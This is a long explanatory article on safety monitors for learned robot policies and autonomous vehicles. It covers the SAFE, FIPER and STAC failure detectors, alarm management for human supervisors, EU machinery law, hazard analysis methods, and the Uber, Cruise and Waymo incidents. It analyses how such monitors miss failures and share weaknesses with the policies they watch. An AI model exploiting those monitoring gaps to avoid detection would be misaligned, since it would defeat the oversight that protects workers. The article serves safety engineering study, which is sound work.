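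A balanced accuracy of 74% could mean detecting 74% of failures with false alarms on 26% of successful runs, or detecting 90% with false alarms on 42%. Either would be hard to tolerate in a warehouse. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, often just as something visibly went wrong, such as a failed second fold. That is early enough to correct a towel fold, but probably too late to save a pallet that has started to slide off the forks.

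In *SAFECAST*, the successor to SAFE, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address changed conditions directly by collecting extra runs with added clutter, swapped objects or reworded instructions. For example, they changed "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They used these runs to train the monitor and set its threshold, then tested it on a Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

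Their measure, F1, combines precision P, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall R, the share of failures that the monitor detected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 scores are averages over nine thresholds. With the policy π0-FAST, the extra runs raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for a monitor that raises an alarm in every run. With the related policy π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still well below the 0.73 for constant alarms. This comparison understates the monitor's usefulness, because F1 does not count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, and a truck that stops on every trip is useless. Even so, an F1 of 0.54 means the improved monitor still missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

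A monitor that Rajaprakash and colleagues trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one they trained and calibrated on the small set of real runs, which is encouraging for developers with little data. But they acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes that the extra runs do not cover, and that their method does not restore a formal guarantee. Someone also has to list changes such as clutter and rewording in advance, which learned monitors were supposed to make unnecessary.

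### Failed tasks and dangerous ones

In these studies, a run fails if the robot does not complete its task in the time allowed. Many such failures are harmless, such as when an arm freezes before it reaches a marker. Some of the runs that Gu and colleagues counted as failures looked fine until time ran out.

A successful run can also be dangerous. If the truck delivers its pallet on time after passing ten centimetres behind a worker, a monitor trained on task success will count the trip as a good example. Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as evidence of safety, and they distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical support and purely empirical results. In those terms, conformal prediction gives statistical support for a claim about false alarms, while the claims about detecting failures remain empirical.

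Engineers could label runs by danger instead of success. This would take more judgement, since deciding whether a truck passed too close to someone is harder than checking whether a marker is in a cup. Dangerous runs are also much rarer than failed ones, at least in a reasonably safe warehouse.

### Slow judgement and fast checks

The monitors differ greatly in speed. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step, under 1% of the policy's own computing time. Xu and colleagues' score took 0.03 to 0.04 s, while STAC, with 256 sampled plans, took 1.45 s on the same hardware. At 2 m/s the truck travels 8 cm in 0.04 s and 2.9 m in 1.45 s. Sampling fewer plans shortens the delay, but even ten samples made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

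Vision-language models are also slow. Xu and colleagues left the vision-language model in STAC's original design out of their comparison to stay as close to real time as possible. Römer and colleagues add that these models raise an alarm only once an error is visible. For example, the alarm would come only after the pallet was already blocking the fire exit.

A model that takes ten seconds to detect a blocked fire exit may be fast enough, because a blocked exit harms nobody until there is a fire. The same model would be far too slow to detect a worker in front of the truck, so several designs combine slow and fast monitors.

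The full version of STAC pairs the consistency check with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. The consistency check can detect a truck that swerves erratically, and the model can detect one that drives smoothly to the wrong bay. *Physical AI* similarly notes that slow task planning and fast corrections can coexist in a control system as long as their outputs remain consistent. For monitors, this means that an "all clear" based on a ten-second-old image must never cancel a fast alarm. The truck could sensibly run the fast checks at every step and the slower vision-language check before it lifts a pallet and after it sets one down.

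Designers also have to decide how to combine the alarms. As an illustration, take two monitors that each detect 80% of failures and raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If their errors are independent, the combinations give:

| Rule | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either monitor triggers | 96% | 9.75% |
| Alarm only if both trigger | 64% | 0.25% |

FIPER, designed by Römer and colleagues, follows the second rule and raises an alarm only when the observations have been unfamiliar and the planned actions uncertain over a short period. A new colour of plastic wrap therefore causes no alarm as long as the planned actions remain certain. Römer and colleagues do not assume that the two signals are independent, because unfamiliar images often make the planned actions uncertain too. They claim only that the combined false-alarm rate stays within the limit set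 for each signal. They report that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

FIPER's drawback is that it will miss confident mistakes. A truck that has misread "exit" may compute its route with little uncertainty, so the action score stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however strange the surroundings are.

### Weaknesses inherited from the policy

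The main objection to learned monitors is that they share the weaknesses of the AI they monitor. FIPER reuses the policy's image encoder, which condenses each image into a short list of numbers, and SAFE takes its input from the policy's last layer. If the encoder cannot distinguish a crouching worker from a carton, the monitor cannot either.

Römer and colleagues' choice is reasonable because a change in the encoder's output is more likely to affect the policy than a change in the raw image, and because the monitor can learn from a small number of runs. But the results on new tasks are consistent with the objection, because SAFE was least accurate where vision-language-action models fail most often.

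A separate encoder would help only partly if it learned from the same images. A monitor may also make little use of the images it receives. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on what the cameras showed.

Defenders reply that the monitor has a much narrower task, since it only has to produce one number while the policy must choose among countless movements. The networks in SAFE have one or two layers and typically train in under a minute. They also learn from failed runs, whereas developers usually train policies to imitate successful demonstrations. The policy's activations can therefore contain signs of failure that the policy has never learned to act on.

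This reply is convincing for dropped objects and missed grasps, which resemble failures in the training data, but weaker for misunderstandings. To identify that "exit" meant the loading bay, the monitor has to interpret the instruction more accurately than the truck did, which is not a narrow task.

The other reply is that a learned monitor need not act alone. It can be allowed to slow or stop the truck but never to override the scanner. If it then misses a failure, the truck is no less safe than it would be without the monitor, and a false alarm only causes a delay, provided that stopping is safe at that moment. Operators can therefore benefit from the monitor even if nobody can guarantee its detection rate.

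That changes if the monitor takes over part of the protective field's function, as with risk estimation, because a weakness shared by the policy and the monitor could then make both fail at once. Kim and colleagues still describe interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature, which is a good reason to keep the scanner's protective field at its full length.

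## Alarms that a human supervisor must answer

Even if a learned monitor detects the pallet blocking the fire exit, stopping the truck won't clear the exit. Someone has to find out where the pallet belongs, decide how urgently it must move, and send a truck or a person to move it. Advocates of human supervision want alarms to go to a person who can make these decisions. Control rooms in refineries and power stations have worked this way for decades. Their engineers have developed good rules for designing alarms, partly because of accidents in which alarms overwhelmed operators.

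### The supervisor in European law

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. This is a device that alerts the supervisor to present or impending danger and gives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to safety.

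The supervisor of the warehouse truck therefore can't tell it to drive faster or take another route to the loading bay. The function must also block his orders unless he can see the truck and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the truck's protective devices are working. If the scanner fails halfway down an aisle, he can't bring the truck back by remote control, and someone has to walk over to it. Read literally, this condition also covers the remote stop, so he couldn't stop a truck whose camera feed had dropped out. A designer can avoid this problem by making the truck stop by itself when the feed fails.

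The machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. This rule covers only the equipment, so a truck has to stop if it loses its connection but may keep driving if its supervisor falls asleep. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor does not have to watch the screen all day. Its general rules on ergonomics also require designers to take account of the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". These rules refer to operators, and lawyers might dispute whether a supervisor counts as one, but the reason for avoiding such monitoring applies to both.

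Under Section 3.3, the machine must perform its safety functions by itself. If the supervisor starts the truck without noticing a worker close to the forks, the truck's own protection must still keep it from moving.

These requirements apply from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The EU amended the regulation in 2026 to align it with the AI Act, but a document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website and a July 2026 article by Eurogip, a French occupational risk organisation, both give the same date.

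### What counts as an alarm

The regulation does not limit how many alerts a supervisor may receive or set a minimum time allowed for answering one. The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have had to work out both. Their main references are the international standard IEC 62682, which contains requirements, and EEMUA 191, which is guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The current British edition of the standard is BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023), and EEMUA 191 is published as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), much of the EEMUA guidance can be adapted to other sectors, and trainers have already used it in rail, transport and nuclear power.

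ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by a company that sells control systems and advises on alarms, compares earlier editions of the two documents. In IEC 62682, too, a signal counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response. A former inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, writes in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. For example, "Truck 7 has finished its delivery" belongs in a log, but "Truck 7's load has shifted" can be an alarm if the supervisor's instructions are to stop the truck, keep workers away, and send someone to restack the pallet.

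Many alarms fail this test. Until the 1970s, every alarm required control panel space and engineering time, so someone had to justify it. ABB points out that engineers can now add one with a mouse click, and many do so for events that need no response. The remedy is a review called rationalisation, in which engineers check each proposed alarm against the plant's written principles, keep those that meet them, and record the reason for each. For the truck, the record would also need to state the response and how long the supervisor has to carry it out.

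### Enough time to respond

The supervisor needs time to carry out the defined response before the situation gets worse, a requirement that also appears in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In a plant with automatic protection, this time runs from the alarm until the protection acts. ABB includes in this time how long the process takes to react to the operator's action.

For example, suppose the truck's battery is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, and automatic protection disconnects it at 60 °C, which would strand the truck in a busy aisle. The supervisor's defined response is to send the truck to a ventilated bay three minutes' drive away. An alarm at 55 °C gives him ten minutes before the battery disconnects, or seven minutes to respond once the drive is subtracted. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance from a British offshore safety organisation, divides a response into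 detection, diagnosis, planning and action. If these take one, two, one and one minutes, he needs five minutes and has two to spare. An alarm at 57 °C would leave him only three minutes to respond, which is too short. An alarm at 45 °C would leave plenty of time but might sound on every hot afternoon.

### Priorities, limits and duplicates

When several alarms arrive together, the supervisor has to know which to answer first. Under IEC 62682, an alarm's priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how much time the supervisor has to prevent them. A pallet leaning over an occupied aisle therefore ranks above one blocking a fire exit, because the leaning pallet could fall within a minute, while the blocked exit is dangerous only in a fire. If half of all alarms had high priority, the label would not help the supervisor choose. ABB recommends giving about 80% of alarms the lowest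 priority, 15% the next, 5% a high priority and less than 1% the top priority.

According to ABB's summary, both documents limit alarms to about one every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a disturbance. Emerson, another control-system maker, uses a looser target of fewer than 12 an hour and recommends action above 18. Instrumentation Tools' forum post *Alarm System Management* mentions a study in which operators were overloaded when they answered 20 or more alarms an hour and made more than 14 control adjustments.

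Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 trucks. If he is to get no more than one alarm every ten minutes, each truck can raise an alarm only about once every 3 hours and 20 minutes. If each truck raises two an hour, he gets 40 alarms an hour, which would take him 80 minutes to answer at two minutes each. A developer who tests one truck at a time might consider two alarms an hour acceptable.

Duplicate alarms can sharply increase the number a supervisor must answer. If a wireless access point fails, all 20 trucks in a fleet may stop, and each may report a lost connection, an unplanned stop and a late delivery, producing 60 alarms within seconds. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Designers could replace the 60 alarms with one that names the access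 point and lists the affected trucks.

Other techniques handle repeating alarms. An alarm that sounds when a load leans by 3° may switch on and off as the truck crosses an uneven floor. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the lean falls below 2°. The supervisor can also "shelve" an alarm, or silence it temporarily. Instrumentation Tools' post warns that shelved and suppressed alarms must return when they matter again. In the wireless failure, for instance, one of the 20 trucks may have stopped with a pallet four metres above a walkway, and the grouped alarm should not hide that truck's own alarm.

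ABB reports that a redesign along these lines at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led the project and sells such services, and other changes may have helped reduce shutdowns. The fall in alarms is easier to trust because engineers can count alarms directly.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of them. Operators kept another unit, the catalytic cracker, running. A control valve on the outlet of a distillation column in the cracker was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept entering the column but could not leave.

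As the column filled, its pressure relief valves released hydrocarbons into the flare system, which is designed to burn off waste gas. Liquid filled a drum meant to keep it away from the flare, then flowed into an outlet pipe, which broke under the load. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded at 1.23 p.m., about five hours after the first disturbances. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused about £48 million in damage.

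In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. This is about 25 times the limit of ten in ten minutes. Even true alarms are useless at this rate, because nobody can diagnose a fault, plan a response and act on it in 2.4 seconds. The investigators also found that the refinery had prioritized the alarms poorly, so the important ones did not stand out.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it could have pointed to the shut valve more clearly than another alarm.

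HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Alarm rules alone can't correct such a decision, but a designer can make the safe choice automatic. If more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, the warehouse trucks could slow down, or finish their current movement and park, until the supervisor has caught up. He would then get fewer new alarms when he is least able to answer them.

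### The tenfold limit

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident. They start with how often the dangerous event occurs and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed:

frequency of harm = frequency of event × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.

The calculation resembles the bow-tie model but normally uses fixed, rounded values that engineers choose during design. Each layer must be able to prevent the harm by itself and not share a cause of failure with the event or with another layer.

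Analysts usually assign a human response to an alarm a failure probability of at least 0.1, so they credit it with reducing risk tenfold at most. If a larger reduction is claimed, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, another forum post, the alarm system, including the operator, counts as a safety-related system. It then needs a suitable safety integrity level, SIL 1 or SIL 2, and should be independent of the ordinary process control. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists both IEC 62682 and IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, as good practice for such cases.

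Suppose that twice a year, a truck in the warehouse leaves a pallet on a high shelf so badly placed that it will fall within ten minutes. A sensor on the shelf raises an alarm, and the supervisor calls the workers out of the aisle. With the usual credit for his response, two dangerous events a year fall to

2 × 0.1 = 0.2 per year.

If the target is 0.0001 per year, or one accident in 10,000 years, the other layers still have to reduce the risk by a factor of

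0.2 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,000.

A safety net that catches 99 of 100 pallets would reduce the risk by a factor of 100. Automatic gates that keep people out of the aisle and fail one time in 20 would reduce it by the remaining factor of 20. Without the supervisor, the net and gates together would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 20,000 instead of 2,000. The supervisor is valuable, but most of the protection has to come from other safeguards.

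The 0.1 probability of failure covers the sensor and display as well as the supervisor. If the sensor and display fail in 3% of cases and he fails in 7% of the rest, the alarm works in 0.97 × 0.93 = about 90% of cases, which uses up almost the entire allowance. A second alarm for the same event would not raise the risk reduction from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred, because both would fail if he were away from his desk. If the alarm came from the same camera that caused the truck to misplace the pallet, an analyst should give it no credit for reducing risk.

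### How quickly drivers take over

The limit of 0.1 is a convention and assumes that the supervisor has enough time. Most experiments on how quickly people respond when an automated machine needs help concern drivers, who sit in the car with the road in front of them and the controls within reach. A remote supervisor will probably be slower, because he has to find out which truck raised the alarm and understand an unfamiliar scene on a screen.

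Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 s on average to respond to a takeover request, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from under 1 s to almost 20 s. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included sound or vibration instead of being purely visual. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

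The time drivers take to resume control of an automated vehicle varies, partly with urgency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing was wrong, and the drivers needed between about 2 and 26 s. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 s before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally made worse manoeuvres.

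If the supervisor takes 2.7 s to respond, the warehouse truck, moving at 2 m/s, travels 5.4 m in that time and another 1.93 m before it stops, 7.3 m in all. If a worker is walking towards the truck, the alarm has to sound when she is more than 14 m away, about three times the 4.5 m length of the protective field. With a response time of 26 s, the truck would stop 54 m from where it was when the alarm sounded. A supervisor can't respond in time to protect someone who steps out from behind a rack.

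### Responses to unreliable alarms

People also learn how far they can trust an alarm. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on another task while alarms sounded. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, so if a quarter were genuine, they tended to answer about a quarter, though they could not know which ones were genuine.

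Experienced professionals may behave differently from the students. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined almost 500 collision alerts from American air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the genuine ones. A controller can check an alert against the radar picture, while the students had no easy way to check theirs. This suggests that the truck's supervisor should get a camera image with each alarm. An image will not be enough if nearly all the alarms are false, which is common when real dangers are rare.

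### Warnings compared with automatic braking

Some cars have only a forward collision warning, while others also brake automatically, which gives a rare chance to compare an alarm with an intervention outside the laboratory. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. The warning alone reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and the warning with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. For such crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

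A larger American study of newer cars, published in 2022 by a partnership of carmakers and the government called PARTS, found a bigger difference. The warning alone reduced these crashes by 16%, and the warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. In the partnership's 2025 update, automatic braking prevented 46% of these crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

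Buyers chose their own cars and some drivers turn the systems off, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. But both studies found a larger benefit from automatic braking, probably because a warning helps only if the driver responds correctly and in time, while automatic braking works even if the driver does nothing. The warnings still prevented a useful share of crashes, which is a reason to keep an alarm alongside an automatic stop.

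The figures are less impressive for pedestrians. The 2025 update found that automatic braking designed for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9%. In 2022, Cicchino found a reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes, but no reduction on unlit roads at night. These results show that an intervention can't protect a person the sensors fail to detect, though they concern cameras and radar on public roads, not safety-rated scanners in a warehouse.

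### Inattentive supervisors

Critics of human supervision argue that it assigns people a task they do badly. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make supervision harder, because designers automate the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, which they then get too little practice handling.

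In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The computer was driving, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It sounded an alert 0.2 s before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

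If an alarm had sounded when the sensors first detected the pedestrian, a driver with an average response time of 2.7 s would have had almost three seconds left to brake or swerve. The driver's inattention was the immediate failure, but Uber had relied on the driver always paying attention. A better design would have combined an early alarm with independent automatic braking, so that a single lapse of attention could not be fatal.

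A supervisor who answers alarms does not have to stare at a screen, and the Machinery Regulation describes the role this way. But he then depends on the monitor and will not be alerted to a danger that it misses. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a commentary on the 2026 EU changes, imagines a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver sees him and brakes just in time. The example supports having a driver who is already looking ahead, but a remote supervisor of 20 trucks would probably see the accident only afterwards, on a recording.

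### Decisions that a stop cannot settle

The case for a supervisor is stronger when decisions are slow, ambiguous or part of the recovery. He has several minutes to deal with the overheating battery, and perhaps longer for the blocked fire exit. He can also draw on knowledge that the truck's sensors can't supply, for example by telephoning the manager to ask what "by the exit" meant, or by finding out that a fire drill is about to start and parking the trucks before fifty people enter the aisles.

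Recovery after a stop may be the supervisor's most regular work. If two trucks block each other in an aisle, both are safe but neither can continue, and someone has to decide which moves first. In Aniculaesei and colleagues' delivery vehicle, a remote driver could authorise slow progress through a narrow gap with a smaller safe zone. Section 3.2.4 of the law doesn't give the warehouse supervisor that option in ordinary work, so he could only move a truck to a safe position or send a colleague to clear the aisle.

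A supervisor who wrongly restarts the truck can cause an accident. For example, his screen does not show a worker kneeling below the truck camera's view. A ceiling camera would show her, and the restart button could stay locked until he has opened that camera's view.

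## Can the hazards be listed before the machine is used?

The locked restart button protects the kneeling worker only because a designer anticipated her situation. Fixed safety functions, verified monitors, and risk models with a fixed set of threats all depend on such foresight. Engineers disagree about how well designers can foresee hazards when a learned model steers a machine through surroundings that other people keep changing.

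One side blames most surprises on poor or missing hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that "many seemingly unanticipated issues can, in fact, be anticipated". They want developers to analyse the hazards of every product with learned components during development. Few developers do this because the work is slow and needs experienced specialists, so they propose that language models draft parts of the analysis while people check the critical steps.

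Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, tried established methods on a self-driving factory vehicle much like the warehouse truck. One of them is HAZOP, in which a team goes through a system part by part, using guide words such as "more" or "late" to think of ways each part could deviate from its design. Chambers, who works for HSE, adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For example, "misinterpretation" leads to the hazard of a vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. The worksheets are conceptual, so they show that the new guide words produce plausible hazards, but not that the resulting list is complete.

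The other side argues that no list of hazards can be complete when a machine works in open surroundings and its behaviour is learned. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which small events in a complex system with tightly linked parts sooner or later combine into an accident that the operators cannot understand as it happens. Learned components make such systems harder to understand. They can also fail in ways that ordinary training in a noisy environment doesn't reveal, and that researchers find only by searching for the worst possible disturbances.

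Williams and Yampolskiy also report a good reply to Perrow, which is that an inevitable accident may not occur within the system's service life. The truck's safety depends on how many dangerous situations its designers overlook and how soon one of them occurs.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns vehicles that are dangerous even when they work as designed, whereas conventional functional safety mainly deals with protection that fails. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's aim as minimising the situations in which nobody can be sure that the vehicle will behave as intended.

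Such a hazard needs a weakness in the design and a condition that triggers it. For example, the truck's camera model might be poor at recognising people against a bright background. If low sun shines through the loading-bay door behind a worker, the truck could drive towards her even though its camera, computer and brakes would all pass their tests.

ISO 21448 divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, illustrated here for the truck:

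| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker crosses a well-lit aisle | Low sun hides a worker from the camera |
| Unknown | The truck copes with a type of trolley its designers never considered | A worker carries a large mirror, which nobody considered either |

Once someone thinks of the mirror, it becomes a known danger instead of an unknown one. The designers still have to improve the camera model, rely on another sensor or ban uncovered mirrors from the aisles. They also have to keep searching for unknown dangers and argue that those that remain are rare enough to accept.

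Test drives are a slow way to search. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance of never meeting it in 1,000 hours of trials is

e^(−1,000/10,000) = 90%.

If a hazard arises on average once every 10,000 operating hours, the designers would need about 30,000 hours of testing for a 95% chance of encountering it even once. A fleet of a hundred trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would encounter it about 60 times in the first year. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one against analysis, because an engineer can anticipate a hazard such as low winter sun without encountering it in a test.

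### System-Theoretic Process Analysis on the truck

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from the way parts interact. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies that theory to AI. The theory treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, acts according to a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process, even though nothing has broken.

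The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a worker or damage to goods. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. This is closer to what ISO 12100 calls a "hazardous situation" than to what it calls a "hazard". For the truck, one such hazard is "the truck is closer to a person than its stopping distance".

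Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information each controller gets back. The warehouse manager closes aisles and assigns jobs through the warehouse software. The learned planner commands the motors, brakes and forks, and receives camera images and wheel speeds. The scanner can override the planner, and the supervisor can stop or restart the truck.

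For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe. Dobbe lists four types of control error, which for the planner's brake command might be:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner does not brake when a worker steps out |
| Unsafe | The planner brakes hard with a loose load raised to full height |
| Badly timed | The planner starts braking when the worker is already too close |
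| Too long or too short | The planner releases the brakes while a second worker is still crossing |

Finally, the analysts look for causes of each error, including missing or outdated information. This step can find hazards that a search for broken components would easily miss. Suppose the manager closes an aisle for stocktaking, and workers sit on the floor to count the lower shelves. The warehouse software sends closures to a truck only when the truck finishes a job, so a truck already on its way there enters at its usual speed. Both the software and the truck work as specified. The analysts would find this hazard by asking when the command to enter an aisle is unsafe and how the planner's information could be out of date. The software could then be changed to send closures immediately.

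STPA could miss a hazard that originates in the training data. Perhaps only experienced workers wore orange vests in the warehouse where the developers recorded the data, and they always stepped aside, so the planner learned to brake later for people in orange. Another warehouse then gives orange vests to visitors, who may not step aside. The analysts have already listed late braking as an unsafe action, and they may have listed "misjudges the person's movement" as a cause. But their diagram doesn't connect vest colour to braking, because nobody designed that connection. They could list vest colour as a possible cause, along with height, posture and many other features, but they wouldn't know which of these affect the planner.

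Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how detailed the list has to be. An engineer specifying a scanner can work from "the truck brakes too late for a person", because the scanner stops the truck whatever the person is wearing. A developer who has to correct the planner or build a monitor for its mistakes needs more detail.

### Tempe, 2018

For the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go:

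| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
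| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. At 1.5 s it planned a path around her, but at 1.2 s that path was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also designed the software to brake at its maximum after the delay only if this could still prevent a collision. Maximum braking no longer could, so the software began to slow the car gradually and sounded the alert, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

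The danger was foreseeable. The median had signs against crossing there, so the city evidently expected some people to try. A one-day count after the crash recorded 66 pedestrians on that stretch, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The road's ten-year crash history included no pedestrian injuries, so a hazard list based only on past accidents would have missed this danger. But Uber's software could already predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. According to Fortune (2019), the Uber unit had no formal safety plan. The crash is therefore better evidence that hazard analysis was missing than that such analysis could not have identified the danger.

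A monitor could have raised an alarm without recognising her as a pedestrian, by keeping her successive positions however the software classified her and checking whether they led towards the car's lane. At 2.5 s before impact, the car was about 47 m away. With a delay of 0.3 s and the software's maximum braking of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 35 m. Even at 1.2 s, the same braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 27 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions. It told the NTSB that the revised system would have started braking more than 4 s before impact, though this is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied.

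### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too. It did not detect that she was underneath it, and it moved again, dragging her 20 ft (6 m). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that this second movement was meant to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", the car industry's term for something close to a safe state.

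Few analysts would have listed a pedestrian thrown from the next lane as a hazard, but they did not need to in order to foresee the dragging. Anyone who asks when it is unsafe to move a vehicle after a collision should soon think of the case where a person may be under it, however that person got there.

The software also had a usable signal. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes how it lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her. It then began the second movement without accounting for having just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. A monitor could have stored that event and kept the vehicle still until a person confirmed where she was. This would not have required a sensor under the floor, because her unknown location should have been reason enough not to move. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost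 immediately, but the robotaxi could move without waiting for their confirmation.

The first impact is harder to judge. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid it, but its software could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit someone. A monitor would have needed to predict a collision between two other road users, which is much harder than keeping a record of an impact.

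### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Traffic law already covers the hazard in the most recent case. Drivers in Texas, for example, must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from the media. NHTSA judged earlier incidents likely, because Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

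Waymo found a software fault that could make a vehicle slow or stop for a school bus and then continue, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company updated the software in November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected software as releases from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse, so an analysis done before the first affected release could not have found it. But Atlanta's schools count violations dating from May, so the problem may be older.

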